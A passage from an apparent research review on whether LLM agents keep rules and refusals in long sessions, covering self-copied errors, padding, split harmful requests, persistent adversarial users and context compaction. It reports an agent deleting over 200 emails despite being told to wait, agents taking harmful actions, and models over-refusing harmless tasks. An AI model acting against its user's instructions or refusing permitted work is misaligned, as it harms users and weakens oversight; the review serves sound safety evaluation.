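Copying also occurs in tasks with clear right answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history and measured its accuracy at the same later turn. More errors in the history led to more new ones, beyond the effect of a long context. Using larger models reduced the effect of length but not the effect of their own errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. More than three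 quarters of the wrong answers repeated one already in the context, although some of these matches would occur by chance on four-option questions.

Instructions may do little to stop an agent from copying its own mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents that repeated a tool call they had just seen fail. Telling them not to repeat it didn't help. When the harness replaced the exact text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong, every model stopped repeating the call word for word. Removing a bad example may therefore work better than adding a rule against following it.

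Copying explains some of Gamage's results better than dilution does. Copying predicts that a requirement the agent follows some of the time can become a habit as examples accumulate, while dilution predicts that compliance will fall. Without the added tools, Nemotron's compliance with the status-line rule rose from 57% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 10 and stayed there. Its compliance with the incident-number rule rose less steadily, from 37% to 100% by turn 25. Gamage argues that copying can't fully account for how well requirements held up, because compliance would then have been high from turn 5 in every model, but copying doesn't require a high starting point.

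The model can also copy earlier responses that break a requirement, which may be why Qwen never got better at adding the audit marker. It included the marker between 23% and 47% of the time at every depth. A later conference abstract of the same study emphasizes copying more. In it, Gamage writes that outputs required by a rule reinforce themselves through the model's history, and that the number of tokens alone does not cause the decline.

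If a model copies its earlier behavior, it could become more or less likely to follow a safety rule, depending on whether it followed the rule before. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 the same question after different earlier exchanges. The model tended to repeat its earlier behavior, and the tendency was stronger for refusals and for telling users what they want to hear than for making up facts. An office assistant that refused to send customer records in the morning may therefore be more likely to refuse in the afternoon, while one that sent them may be more likely to send them again.

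### Old and new rules in the same conversation

Longer conversations show a similar decline. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations. They took their rules from what real users had asked of chatbots, such as answering in at most 100 words or using no pronouns. They kept only rules that models usually break when nobody states them, so a high compliance rate can't just reflect the models' habits, as it could in Gamage's experiment.

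With a single rule stated at the start, average accuracy was 26% lower at turn 50 than at turn 1. It was 38% lower with three rules stated at the start, and 63% lower with rules added one at a time until there were three. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% in these three setups. The abstract gives smaller figures, including a loss of just over 11% for a single rule, which are closer to Gemini's results than to the average.

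A response counted as correct only if it followed every rule, so the larger losses with three rules could have occurred even if the rules didn't interfere with one another. Suppose a model follows each rule 90% of the time at turn 1 and 64% at turn 50. If failures are independent, it will follow all three rules 73% of the time at turn 1 and 26% at turn 50. A session that starts with one rule and ends with three would go from 90% to 26%. Even so, models did worse when the third rule came later than when they had all three from the start, possibly because the history by then contained many responses that didn't follow the newer rules.

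The best evidence on dilution comes from conversations in which a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. After each replacement, accuracy returned to its level at turn 1. At turn 41, a new short rule makes up about the same tiny share of the context as an equally long rule still in force from turn 1. If token share determined compliance, the model would follow both equally badly. The new rule has the advantages of being recent and not yet having been broken by the model. After recovering, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation, and Canaverde and colleagues don't establish why.

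Other evidence suggests that recency matters. Kutomanov describes an older benchmark, MMMT-IF, in which up to six format requirements accumulated over 20 turns and the share that models followed fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by 22 points on average. This fits the view that a rule can lose force as it gets farther from the end of the input, even if its share of the tokens isn't the cause. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a small, similar example. Llama 3.1 8B went over a word limit as the user's style requests came into conflict with it, then returned to the limit after a reminder, while GPT-4.1 kept to it throughout.

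SEQUOR has weaknesses of its own. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, possibly including the rule from turn 1, so some of the single-rule decline may come from missing rules. Missing rules can't explain the 27% fall in average accuracy in a mixed test where every active rule had appeared within the last 15 turns, although the number of active rules also varied in that test. Canaverde and colleagues also used a judge model that, in a separate check, wrongly marked 11.5% of compliant responses as violations. These errors make the accuracy figures too low but shouldn't produce a decline over time unless the responses become harder to judge.

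### Prohibitions and requirements

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found nearly the opposite of Gamage's pattern. Three models had to follow a format rule, such as avoiding commas in an essay, while also completing a second task, such as a math problem or a news summary. The second task lowered compliance by an average of 6 to 10 points, depending on the model. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall when the second task was a math problem, and compliance with the ban on commas fell 11 points in one model and not at all in the other two. Compliance with requirements to end with an exact phrase fell 17, 50 and 17 points in the three models.

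Some of that loss may come from the way the test combined tasks. If a user asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds a math problem, a model might reasonably end the essay with the phrase and put the math answer after it. The checker would count this as a failure because the whole response had to end with the phrase. The results for each type of rule also come from only six prompts, repeated with different added tasks. Every test used a single turn, so Mittal's experiment shows the effect of adding tasks, not of lengthening a session.

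Mittal and Gamage explain their results in incompatible ways. Mittal says prohibitions hold up because the model can apply them with every word it writes, while Gamage says they weaken because the model has to suppress its default behavior at every step. Both explanations start from the fact that prohibitions apply continuously, and neither study tested its explanation separately.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the explanations. In both experiments, models rarely broke bans on particular words. The large declines in compliance were for bans on things that the task encourages, such as bullet points in an incident summary. Compliance with requirements also varied. Qwen and Nemotron often left out Gamage's audit marker, which had to come at the end of each response, and Mittal's models had the most trouble with requirements of that kind. How tempting a rule is to break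 and when it applies seem to matter at least as much as whether it is a prohibition.

In Gamage's results, Mistral included the incident number in every summary at turn 13 but broke the bullet-point rule in 63% of them. An operator who checks only for the status line and incident number could therefore miss that the agent is breaking other rules. For this reason, the office assistant's log should record where it sends customer records, not just whether its messages have the right format.

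### Tokens and turns

If rules weaken as a session grows, an operator needs to know whether to limit the number of turns or the amount of text. Gamage concludes that the number of tokens matters rather than the number of turns, because only tokens were clearly associated with failures in a statistical model that included both. The compliance rates for the bullet-point rule don't fit this conclusion well.

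| Model and tools | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no added tools | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral, 20 added tools | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen, no added tools | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen, 20 added tools | 10% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 3% | 7% |

The added tools put roughly 10,000 more tokens in the context, which was associated with a 23-point drop in Mistral's compliance at turn 5. From turn 10 onward, Mistral did no worse with the extra tokens than without them, but its compliance kept falling as the session went on. The added tools lowered Qwen's compliance so much at turn 5 that it had little room to fall further.

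The statistical model also can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content. The trials with the most tokens often included descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which could distract an agent investigating a cloud application. The neutral descriptions did less harm despite being longer, averaging 620 tokens each compared with 482, so the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the harm.

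Gamage also says that the added tools push the policy out of the range of effective attention. Many systems put tool descriptions near the start of the context, before the conversation. In those systems, the added text would come before the policy file and wouldn't move the policy further from the request for a summary. It could still reduce the policy's share of the tokens, so future tests should vary distance and token share separately.

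The number of turns isn't a satisfactory measure either, because each turn adds text, moves the rule further away and leaves another response for the model to copy. None of these studies varied all three independently. The within-session decline that McMillan observed in coding agents could also come from any or all of these changes. An operator therefore can't take a safe number of turns or tokens from one of these experiments and apply it to another agent.

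### Formatting rules as stand-ins for safety rules

Attention depends on content, and so did the effect of the added tool descriptions. This weakens Gamage's case for using formatting rules as stand-ins, which relies on attention working the same way for every prohibition.

The two cases probably differ most in how often the rule applies. By turn 25, the debugging agent may have many of its own violations of the bullet-point rule to copy. The office assistant has none when it receives its first forbidden request, so the part of the decline that comes from copying violations shouldn't carry over. It also has no earlier refusals to copy, although the request itself may act as a cue for the rule.

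The starting rates also differ. Mistral already broke the bullet-point rule in 27% of summaries at turn 5, while the models in Chen's experiment never broke a company policy that was in view. This suggests that models treat a ban on emailing outsiders more seriously than a ban on bullet points, at least in short contexts. But far fewer failures are acceptable for a safety rule. Thirty trials would be too few to detect a drop in compliance from 99.9% to 99%, which would mean ten times as many leaks.

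The office assistant's operator can test whether the rule loses force by making the same forbidden request after three different histories. The first is a short session, the second is a full day of ordinary emails and spreadsheets with no earlier occasion to break the rule, and the third is the same day with one earlier message in which the assistant sent records to an outsider. Lower compliance after the ordinary day than after the short session would show that the longer history weakens the rule, although it wouldn't show whether dilution or distance was the cause. A further drop after the day with the violation would show that the assistant copies its own mistakes. In that case, the harness should remove or rewrite a violation as soon as it detects one.

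## Checking whether built-in refusals hold in a long context

Developers mostly use short prompts to test built-in norms, such as refusing to send customers' identity numbers to a stranger. Refusals become rarer in some experiments with longer contexts and more common in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the added text, which can be random tokens, a history of ordinary work, a user's repeated demands or scattered pieces of the harmful request. Some test results also don't show whether an agent has become safer or has stopped working.

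### Padding harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation, with harmless tasks for comparison. The agents worked with simulated tools. Each task included detailed steps and a hint about which tool to use first, so that agents would rarely fail because they planned poorly. A judge model recorded refusals, and a separate score measured how much of each task the agent completed.

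The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, reference text on a related topic, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them.

When random tokens were added after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. Its rate at 200,000 tokens is given as about 10% in the paper's abstract, but as half the original rate, or about 40%, in the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high throughout.

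The padding also hurt performance on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%. Grok's fell to zero, with most of the drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, even though its context window is 2 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points.

Padding after the task lowered scores on harmful tasks faster than padding before it, possibly because it separated the instructions from the work. The comparison measured how much of the harmful tasks the agents completed, so it doesn't show whether position affects refusals. In the office assistant's session, the day's earlier emails come before a new request, where padding lowered scores more slowly, but anything the assistant reads while working on the request comes after it.

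Real sessions don't contain 200,000 random tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and they accessed the models through outside services whose own safety filters may have affected the results.

### Telling safety from incapacity

An agent completes a harmful task only if it doesn't refuse and is able to do the work:

$$\text{harm rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{completion rate when it doesn't refuse}.$$

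Suppose an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 90% of the rest, for a harm rate of 18%. After 200,000 tokens of padding, it refuses only 10% but can't complete any of the others, so its harm rate is zero. It looks safer even though it has lost most of its refusals. If a better harness restored its 90% completion rate but not its refusals, its harm rate would be 81%. Grok's results look much like this if the abstract's figure is correct.

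Harmless tasks of similar difficulty help separate the two factors. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its agents did less harm when they had to discover more of the situation themselves, but the overall rate of harm couldn't show whether they had refused or had failed to work out what was going on.

Tests of late-2026 models have the same problem. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary computer tasks that would harm someone if the agent ignored facts on different screens. For example, one page lists a hot tub's temperature, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water that hot. Each task had a harmless version that differed in one fact, such as cooler water.

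| Model and reasoning effort | Carried out the harmful action | Completed the harmless twin | Stopped the twin early | Never finished the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 78.4% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 41.8% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high | 0.2% | 24.2% | 1.1% | 74.7% |

GPT-6.1-sol's 0.2% harm rate at high effort is weak evidence of caution, because the model ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks and most of the harmless ones. At low effort, it finished most of the harmless tasks and still rarely did harm, so it must usually have noticed the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never ran out of steps, but it over-refused, stopping a fifth of the harmless tasks.

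In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted explicit refusals separately from harmful outcomes. The open-weight agents they tested never refused, and larger ones tended to do more harm, probably because they were better at finishing the tasks. If an agent does little harm only because it is incapable, a more capable replacement may do much more.

An agent may also do something harmful before it refuses. In the padding experiment, a small share of refusals came after the agent had used a tool. Long padding increased that share, especially for Grok.

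### Safety after ordinary tasks

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* that agents became safer as a session went on. They measured depth as the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed before it received a harmful request, so at depth 0 the harmful request came first. Depth doesn't count tokens or turns, and one task could take several tool calls.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models on 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, including banking and email. The ordinary tasks were unrelated to safety. A judge model counted a run as safe if the agent did not attempt the harmful action. The researchers repeated the test with an 18-word instruction in the system prompt to prioritize user safety and politely refuse requests that seemed harmful.

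| Model | Default prompt, depth 0 | Default prompt, depth 20 | Safety prompt, depth 0 | Safety prompt, depth 1 | Safety prompt, depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 57.8% | 14.8% | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 80.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 68.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 79.1% | 77.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 67.4% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
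| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |

With the default prompt, every model was 9 to 52 points safer after 20 tasks. Average scores on two benchmarks of ordinary tool use hardly changed, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the gains. With the safety prompt, most of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement came after a single completed task. A test that starts a new session for every harmful request would therefore greatly underestimate this model's safety later in a session.

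Sun and colleagues call the gap structural because the safety prompt didn't close it, but the prompt did close it for one of the seven models, Qwen3.5-9B. For Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt alone narrowed the gap almost as much as completing 20 ordinary tasks. Adding the prompt also takes much less work than having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it can receive harmful requests, as they recommend. They didn't measure whether the prompt made the models refuse more harmless requests.

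### The "agent persona" explanation

Sun and colleagues suggest that a history of ordinary tasks activates an "agent persona" that makes a model more cautious. They found that the models' internal states moved toward a region associated with safe behavior as depth increased. Anything that made the models safer would probably produce a similar shift, so this finding doesn't identify the cause.

Their experiments with artificial histories are a better test. In some, they kept the task requests but replaced the agent's work with a stock reply such as "Sure, I can help." In others, they replaced the requests and the replies with random text or empty messages. The table shows the share of safe runs at depth 20 with the default prompt.

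| Model | Real tasks completed | Real requests, stock replies | Random text | Empty messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8% | 90.5% | 70.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 85.8% | 36.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 71.2% | 37.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 79.1% | 83.7% | 56.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4% | 72.1% | 77.2% | 65.3% |

The persona explanation can't account for the whole pattern. It implies that real work should help more than meaningless text, but random text made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B safer than real work did. Empty messages helped Llama-3.3-70B almost as much as real work, but they made both Qwen3 models less safe than having no history at all. Real requests do seem to matter, since adding them to an otherwise empty history raised the safe share by an average of 17 points across all seven models.

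The stock replies made the Llama models much safer than real work did, but they also gave the models examples of answering a request without using any tools. After 20 such replies, Llama-3.1-8B's score on one tool-use benchmark fell from 79% to 50%, so some of its apparent safety probably came from being less able to act.

These results also reduce the conflict with the padding experiment. In both studies, meaningless text made some models more cautious and others less so. Completed tasks made all seven of Sun and colleagues' models safer, including on AgentHarm, where the safe share rose by an average of 23 points. A day of office work is more like completed tasks than random tokens. But 20 short tasks probably add far less than 200,000 tokens, so the benefit might not last through a very long session.

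### Histories that make an agent less safe

Agents can also pick up unsafe habits from ordinary work. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. The study tested mostly one model family in scenarios designed to reveal such failures, so it doesn't show how often they happen. It still suggests that operators shouldn't warm up an agent with tasks that reward skipping checks.

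A user who keeps pressing a harmful request has a stronger effect. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who never gave up. Across three open-weight chat models and two harmful requests, 85% to 100% of first responses were safe, but only 15% to 44% were safe by message 101, the model's 51st response.

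The simulated user's messages generally became less overtly harmful over time, while the model's responses became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions stayed in the context and made further ones more likely, which fits the evidence that models copy their own outputs. The conversations continued after the first unsafe response, so the figures for later turns include many conversations in which the model had already responded unsafely. They don't show how a model would respond to its first harmful request after a long, harmless session.

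### Requests scattered through a long text

A long context can also make it harder for a model to recognize a harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 chat models on 100 harmful requests. Each request appeared whole or as two to four incomplete pieces that the model had to combine. The user's question was neutral and asked only for the procedure that the text described. The table shows the average share of safe responses.

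| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Several pieces | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Splitting the request lowered the safe share much more than adding text did. Splitting alone lowered it by 45 points, and adding 64,000 tokens of text from books lowered it by another 13. When the request was in one piece, the same amount of text lowered it by only 5 points.

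The study counted any response as safe if it didn't fully carry out the harmful request, so a model could score well by failing to put the pieces of a split request together. To check for this, the researchers split harmless requests in the same way. Three models reconstructed these at least 95% of the time, which suggests that few of the safe responses to split requests occurred because a model couldn't reconstruct them. The results for unsplit requests are less certain. With 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-20b responded safely to 99% of the harmful ones but answered only 75% of the harmless ones correctly, so it may have overlooked some of the harmful requests.

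With 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses to split requests rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort. A system prompt that told the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm also helped. The researchers tested that prompt for downsides on 100 harmless questions about sensitive topics.

| Model | Safe responses, without and with the prompt | Harmless questions refused, without and with the prompt |
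|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68%, 97% | 4.7%, 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20%, 76% | 3.3%, 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 99% | 2.3%, 13.3% |

GPT-4.1 improved the most and didn't refuse more harmless questions, but it still gave unsafe responses 24% of the time. GPT-5.2 became almost completely safe by this measure, but it refused nearly six times as many harmless questions. An operator can't assume that the prompt will affect refusals of harmless questions the same way in every model.

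Chat results may also make agents look safer than they are. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, a model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence and 74% when it had to make a tool call.

Zhou and colleagues found that a general reminder also helped agents, but less than a specific warning. With neither, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning took the harmful action in 50% of runs. A sentence in the system prompt telling it to check the screen for anything unsafe lowered this to 28%, and its completion rate on harmless tasks fell by 2.7 percentage points. When the user's request named the danger, the model took the harmful action in only 2% of runs. When the researchers showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, those using reasoning said to stop in at least 90% of the harmful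 tasks, so most of the failures can't be explained by models not recognizing the danger.

These tasks could be completed in as few as 10 to 12 steps, so they don't show how well the refusals of late-2026 models hold up after 100,000 tokens. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with long histories, but it examined in-context rules rather than built-in refusals. The model followed those rules less reliably when it had to recover them from the history.

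### Testing the office assistant's refusals

The company can test the assistant by asking it to send a file of identity numbers to a stranger, first in a new session and then after a full day of ordinary work. In a third version, the request names only the file and the recipient, and the assistant has to learn from a spreadsheet that the file contains identity numbers and from an earlier email that the recipient is a stranger. Each version also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a request to send the same person a public price list.

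If the assistant sends the identity numbers less often after a day's work but still sends the price list, it has probably become safer. If it sends neither, the test can't show whether it would refuse the harmful request when working properly. The company should also check what the assistant did before each refusal, because it may already have copied the file to a shared folder.

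## Keeping rules when the session history is summarized

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, work on her real inbox. She had tried OpenClaw for weeks on a test inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which the agent keeps running deletion commands while Yue asks what it is doing. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

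Goldman (2026) reports, in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Yue's explanation that the agent lost her original instruction while working in the real inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the loss to compaction. The real inbox was larger than the test inbox, so it filled the context window, and the compacted history no longer contained her instruction. This is plausible, but a single incident can't show whether the agent would have waited if the instruction had still been in its context.

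### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with a simulated inbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its user asked it to suggest which emails to delete, but not to act until told. The deletion tool had no approval step, so the instruction was the only safeguard against unapproved deletions. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary generated with OpenClaw's summarizing prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

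The agent deleted nothing before its session history was summarized. Afterward, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

These figures are less precise than they look because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages such as "Keep going." The zero rate before compaction also comes from 20 histories, so it is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The agent was also still reading the inbox at that point, so it may have had less reason to start deleting.

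A comparison within the experiment avoids these problems. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summaries and inbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore caused many of the deletions, but probably not all. In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. An agent that starts from such a summary may delete emails even after a reminder.

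### What happens during compaction

Compaction starts when the context reaches a set size. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's documentation page *Compaction* lists a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts compaction at 90% of the context window by default.

The harness then prompts a model to summarize the session, usually by adding a request at the end of the history. Anthropic's standard prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, calls for anything that would help to continue the task, including the task's state, the next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt has a fixed set of headings, one of which is for constraints and preferences. AWS warns that a custom prompt completely replaces the default, so an operator who writes one has to include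 a request to keep the rules.

Next, the harness replaces the old history with the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists settings that also keep the most recent turns word for word. The summary is usually very short. When Wang and colleagues compacted histories of 100,000 tokens, the summaries averaged about 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of history.

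The agent then continues from the system prompt, the summary and anything the harness reloads. It can recover facts about its work by opening the files it has changed, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the old messages.

### Where an instruction survives

The harness reloads different content depending on the product. The table shows what happens in Claude Code, according to Anthropic and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

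| Where the instruction is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Still there in full |
| Main project instruction file, rules for the whole project, automatic memory | Claude Code reloads them from disk |
| Rules for particular files, instruction files in subfolders | Only in the summary, if at all, until the agent next opens a matching file |
| Skills | Claude Code reloads them but cuts long ones short |
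| Other files the agent has read or edited | Claude Code reloads up to five, but only the names of those over 5,000 tokens |
| Messages in the conversation | Only in the summary, if at all |

A rule in a subfolder's instruction file can therefore be missing for a while. If the agent deletes the whole subfolder without first opening a file in it, the rule may not reload in time. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must survive summarization to the main project file.

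Chen gave three models the same company rules in four places and then compacted the session history. Compaction didn't increase violations when the rules were in the system prompt, which the harness preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user instruction, by 45 when they were in a memory entry and by 33 when they were in a tool's output.

The memory entry did badly because Chen's harness compacted it with the rest of the history, whereas Claude Code reloads its memory from disk. An operator therefore can't tell from the name "memory" whether a rule stored there will survive compaction. The office assistant's customer-records rule is in the system prompt and should survive. But if an employee tells the assistant in the morning not to contact a customer until the lawyers have replied, that instruction exists only in the conversation, as Yue's did.

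### How often summaries keep a rule

After the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues conducted a larger study of retention, meaning whether a rule is still in the context after compaction. They wrote 15 rules that a user might give. Some resembled safety rules, such as never sending email on the user's behalf or never opening a confidential folder. Others concerned research habits or style, such as searching the web before answering or using metric units. Each test put one rule in the first user message of a long history, and a judge model checked whether the summary still stated it. The judge agreed with a human on all 50 summaries sampled.

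On average, only 17% of the rules remained after summarization, but results varied widely, and the table shows some of them. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool-use sessions | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, last five turns kept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
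| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-mini kept half of the rules on average, while the other methods together kept about 6%. Its rates also varied the most. With OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 98% of the rules in research sessions and 7% in chats. The chats were the least realistic histories, because each stitched together about 128 separate conversations on related topics. A summarizer could easily mistake a rule at the start of such a history for part of a finished conversation, even though the rule began "For the rest of this session." But the open models still lost at least 80% of the rules in the 100,000-token research sessions, which were not stitched together.

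When the researchers added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint from the user, retention in chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B. Both models still lost more than 60% of the rules.

Summaries of shorter histories keep more of the rules. In tool-use sessions, they kept up to about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long. Summaries were nearly as long for short histories as for long ones, so they had room for a larger share of a short history. This seems to favor summarizing early, but that also means summarizing more often. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 59% of the rules from the start of a 50,000-token history and 36% from the start of a 100,000-token history. If losses were independent, summarizing twice at 50,000 tokens would keep 35% of the rules, about the same as summarizing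 once at 100,000. The researchers measured single summaries and didn't test which schedule is better over a whole session.

Summaries kept rules more often when they appeared near the end of the history. In the 100,000-token tool-use sessions, the same summarizer and prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. This differs from the U shape that Liu and colleagues found for facts. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a rule's distance from the summary request, which comes at the end. When they halved the history, retention rose most for rules at the start and hardly at all for rules at the end, as this explanation predicts. A summarizer might also treat recent instructions as more likely to still apply, which would produce much the same results.

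Emphatic wording has a smaller effect. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt kept 9% of plainly worded rules. It kept 22% when "This is an important constraint:" came before the rule, 19% when the rule began with "For the rest of this session," and 24% with both. With OpenClaw's prompt, the rates were 24%, 38%, 36% and 37%, in the same order. Users should therefore label important rules as important, although most of the rules labeled this way were still lost.

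### Whether the agent breaks a missing rule

Wang and colleagues measured how much the loss of a rule mattered by giving gpt-oss-120b a request that tested the rule and varying what came before it. The table shows compliance with six of the rules, including asking before acting, not sending emails and staying out of a confidential folder. The agent could answer freely or call a tool.

| What the model had before the request | Compliance |
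|---|---|
| The full history, without the rule | 28% |
| The full history, with the rule in the first message | 73% |
| A summary of the history that had contained the rule | 32% |
| A summary, followed by the rule | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect. The comparison also bears on whether models follow rules less often in a long context. The model broke the rule more than a quarter of the time when the rule was still present but about 100,000 tokens back, and almost never when the rule came right after a short summary. Context length and the rule's distance changed together, so it's unclear which mattered, but the history was much longer than the 5,900 tokens in Chen's check.

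Compaction can't weaken a rule much if the rule already has little influence. In a version with two-option questions, Qwen3-30B chose the compliant answer 45% of the time without the rule and 46% with it at the start of the full history. After compaction, that rose to 60%, even though the summaries kept fewer than a fifth of the rules.

Losing a rule also matters less when the model tends to do what the rule requires anyway. The researchers collected 126 constraints from real requests for software changes and the coding sessions that followed. No summarizer kept more than 29% of them, yet after compaction the model still chose the compliant option at least 80% of the time. It did so 80% of the time even with a compression method that kept under 1% of the constraints.

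### Violations after compaction in Chen's experiment

Chen's nine tasks tested five company policies, such as a spending limit, and four built-in norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Every task ended with a request that its rule prohibited, and each of seven models attempted every task three times. No model broke a rule that was in its context, but after one compaction the average violation rate was 30%. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini and 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

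Each of these rates comes from only 27 trials, so GLM-5.1's true rate could be as high as about 10% even though it scored 0%. The small samples also weaken Chen's claim that compaction can be worse than never stating a rule. DeepSeek broke the rules in 59% of trials after compaction and in 37% when it had never been given them, a difference of six trials that could be due to chance. The overall increase is much more certain. In a repeat with five of the models and twice as many trials per model, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

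In 405 trials with a summarized history, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it left out. Summaries that keep rules might differ in other ways from summaries that don't, so Chen also edited some by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when it was missing from the summary, and in none after Chen put it back.

Compaction increased violations by 67 points for a rule to write only in English, by 62 for a ban on emailing outsiders and by 43 for a $100 spending limit. It did not change how often models disclosed a customer's Social Security number or disabled audit logging. The summaries may have dropped the rules against those two actions just as often without affecting behavior, because models usually refuse such requests even without a written rule.

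Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company policies. The table gives violation rates from 15 trials each.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
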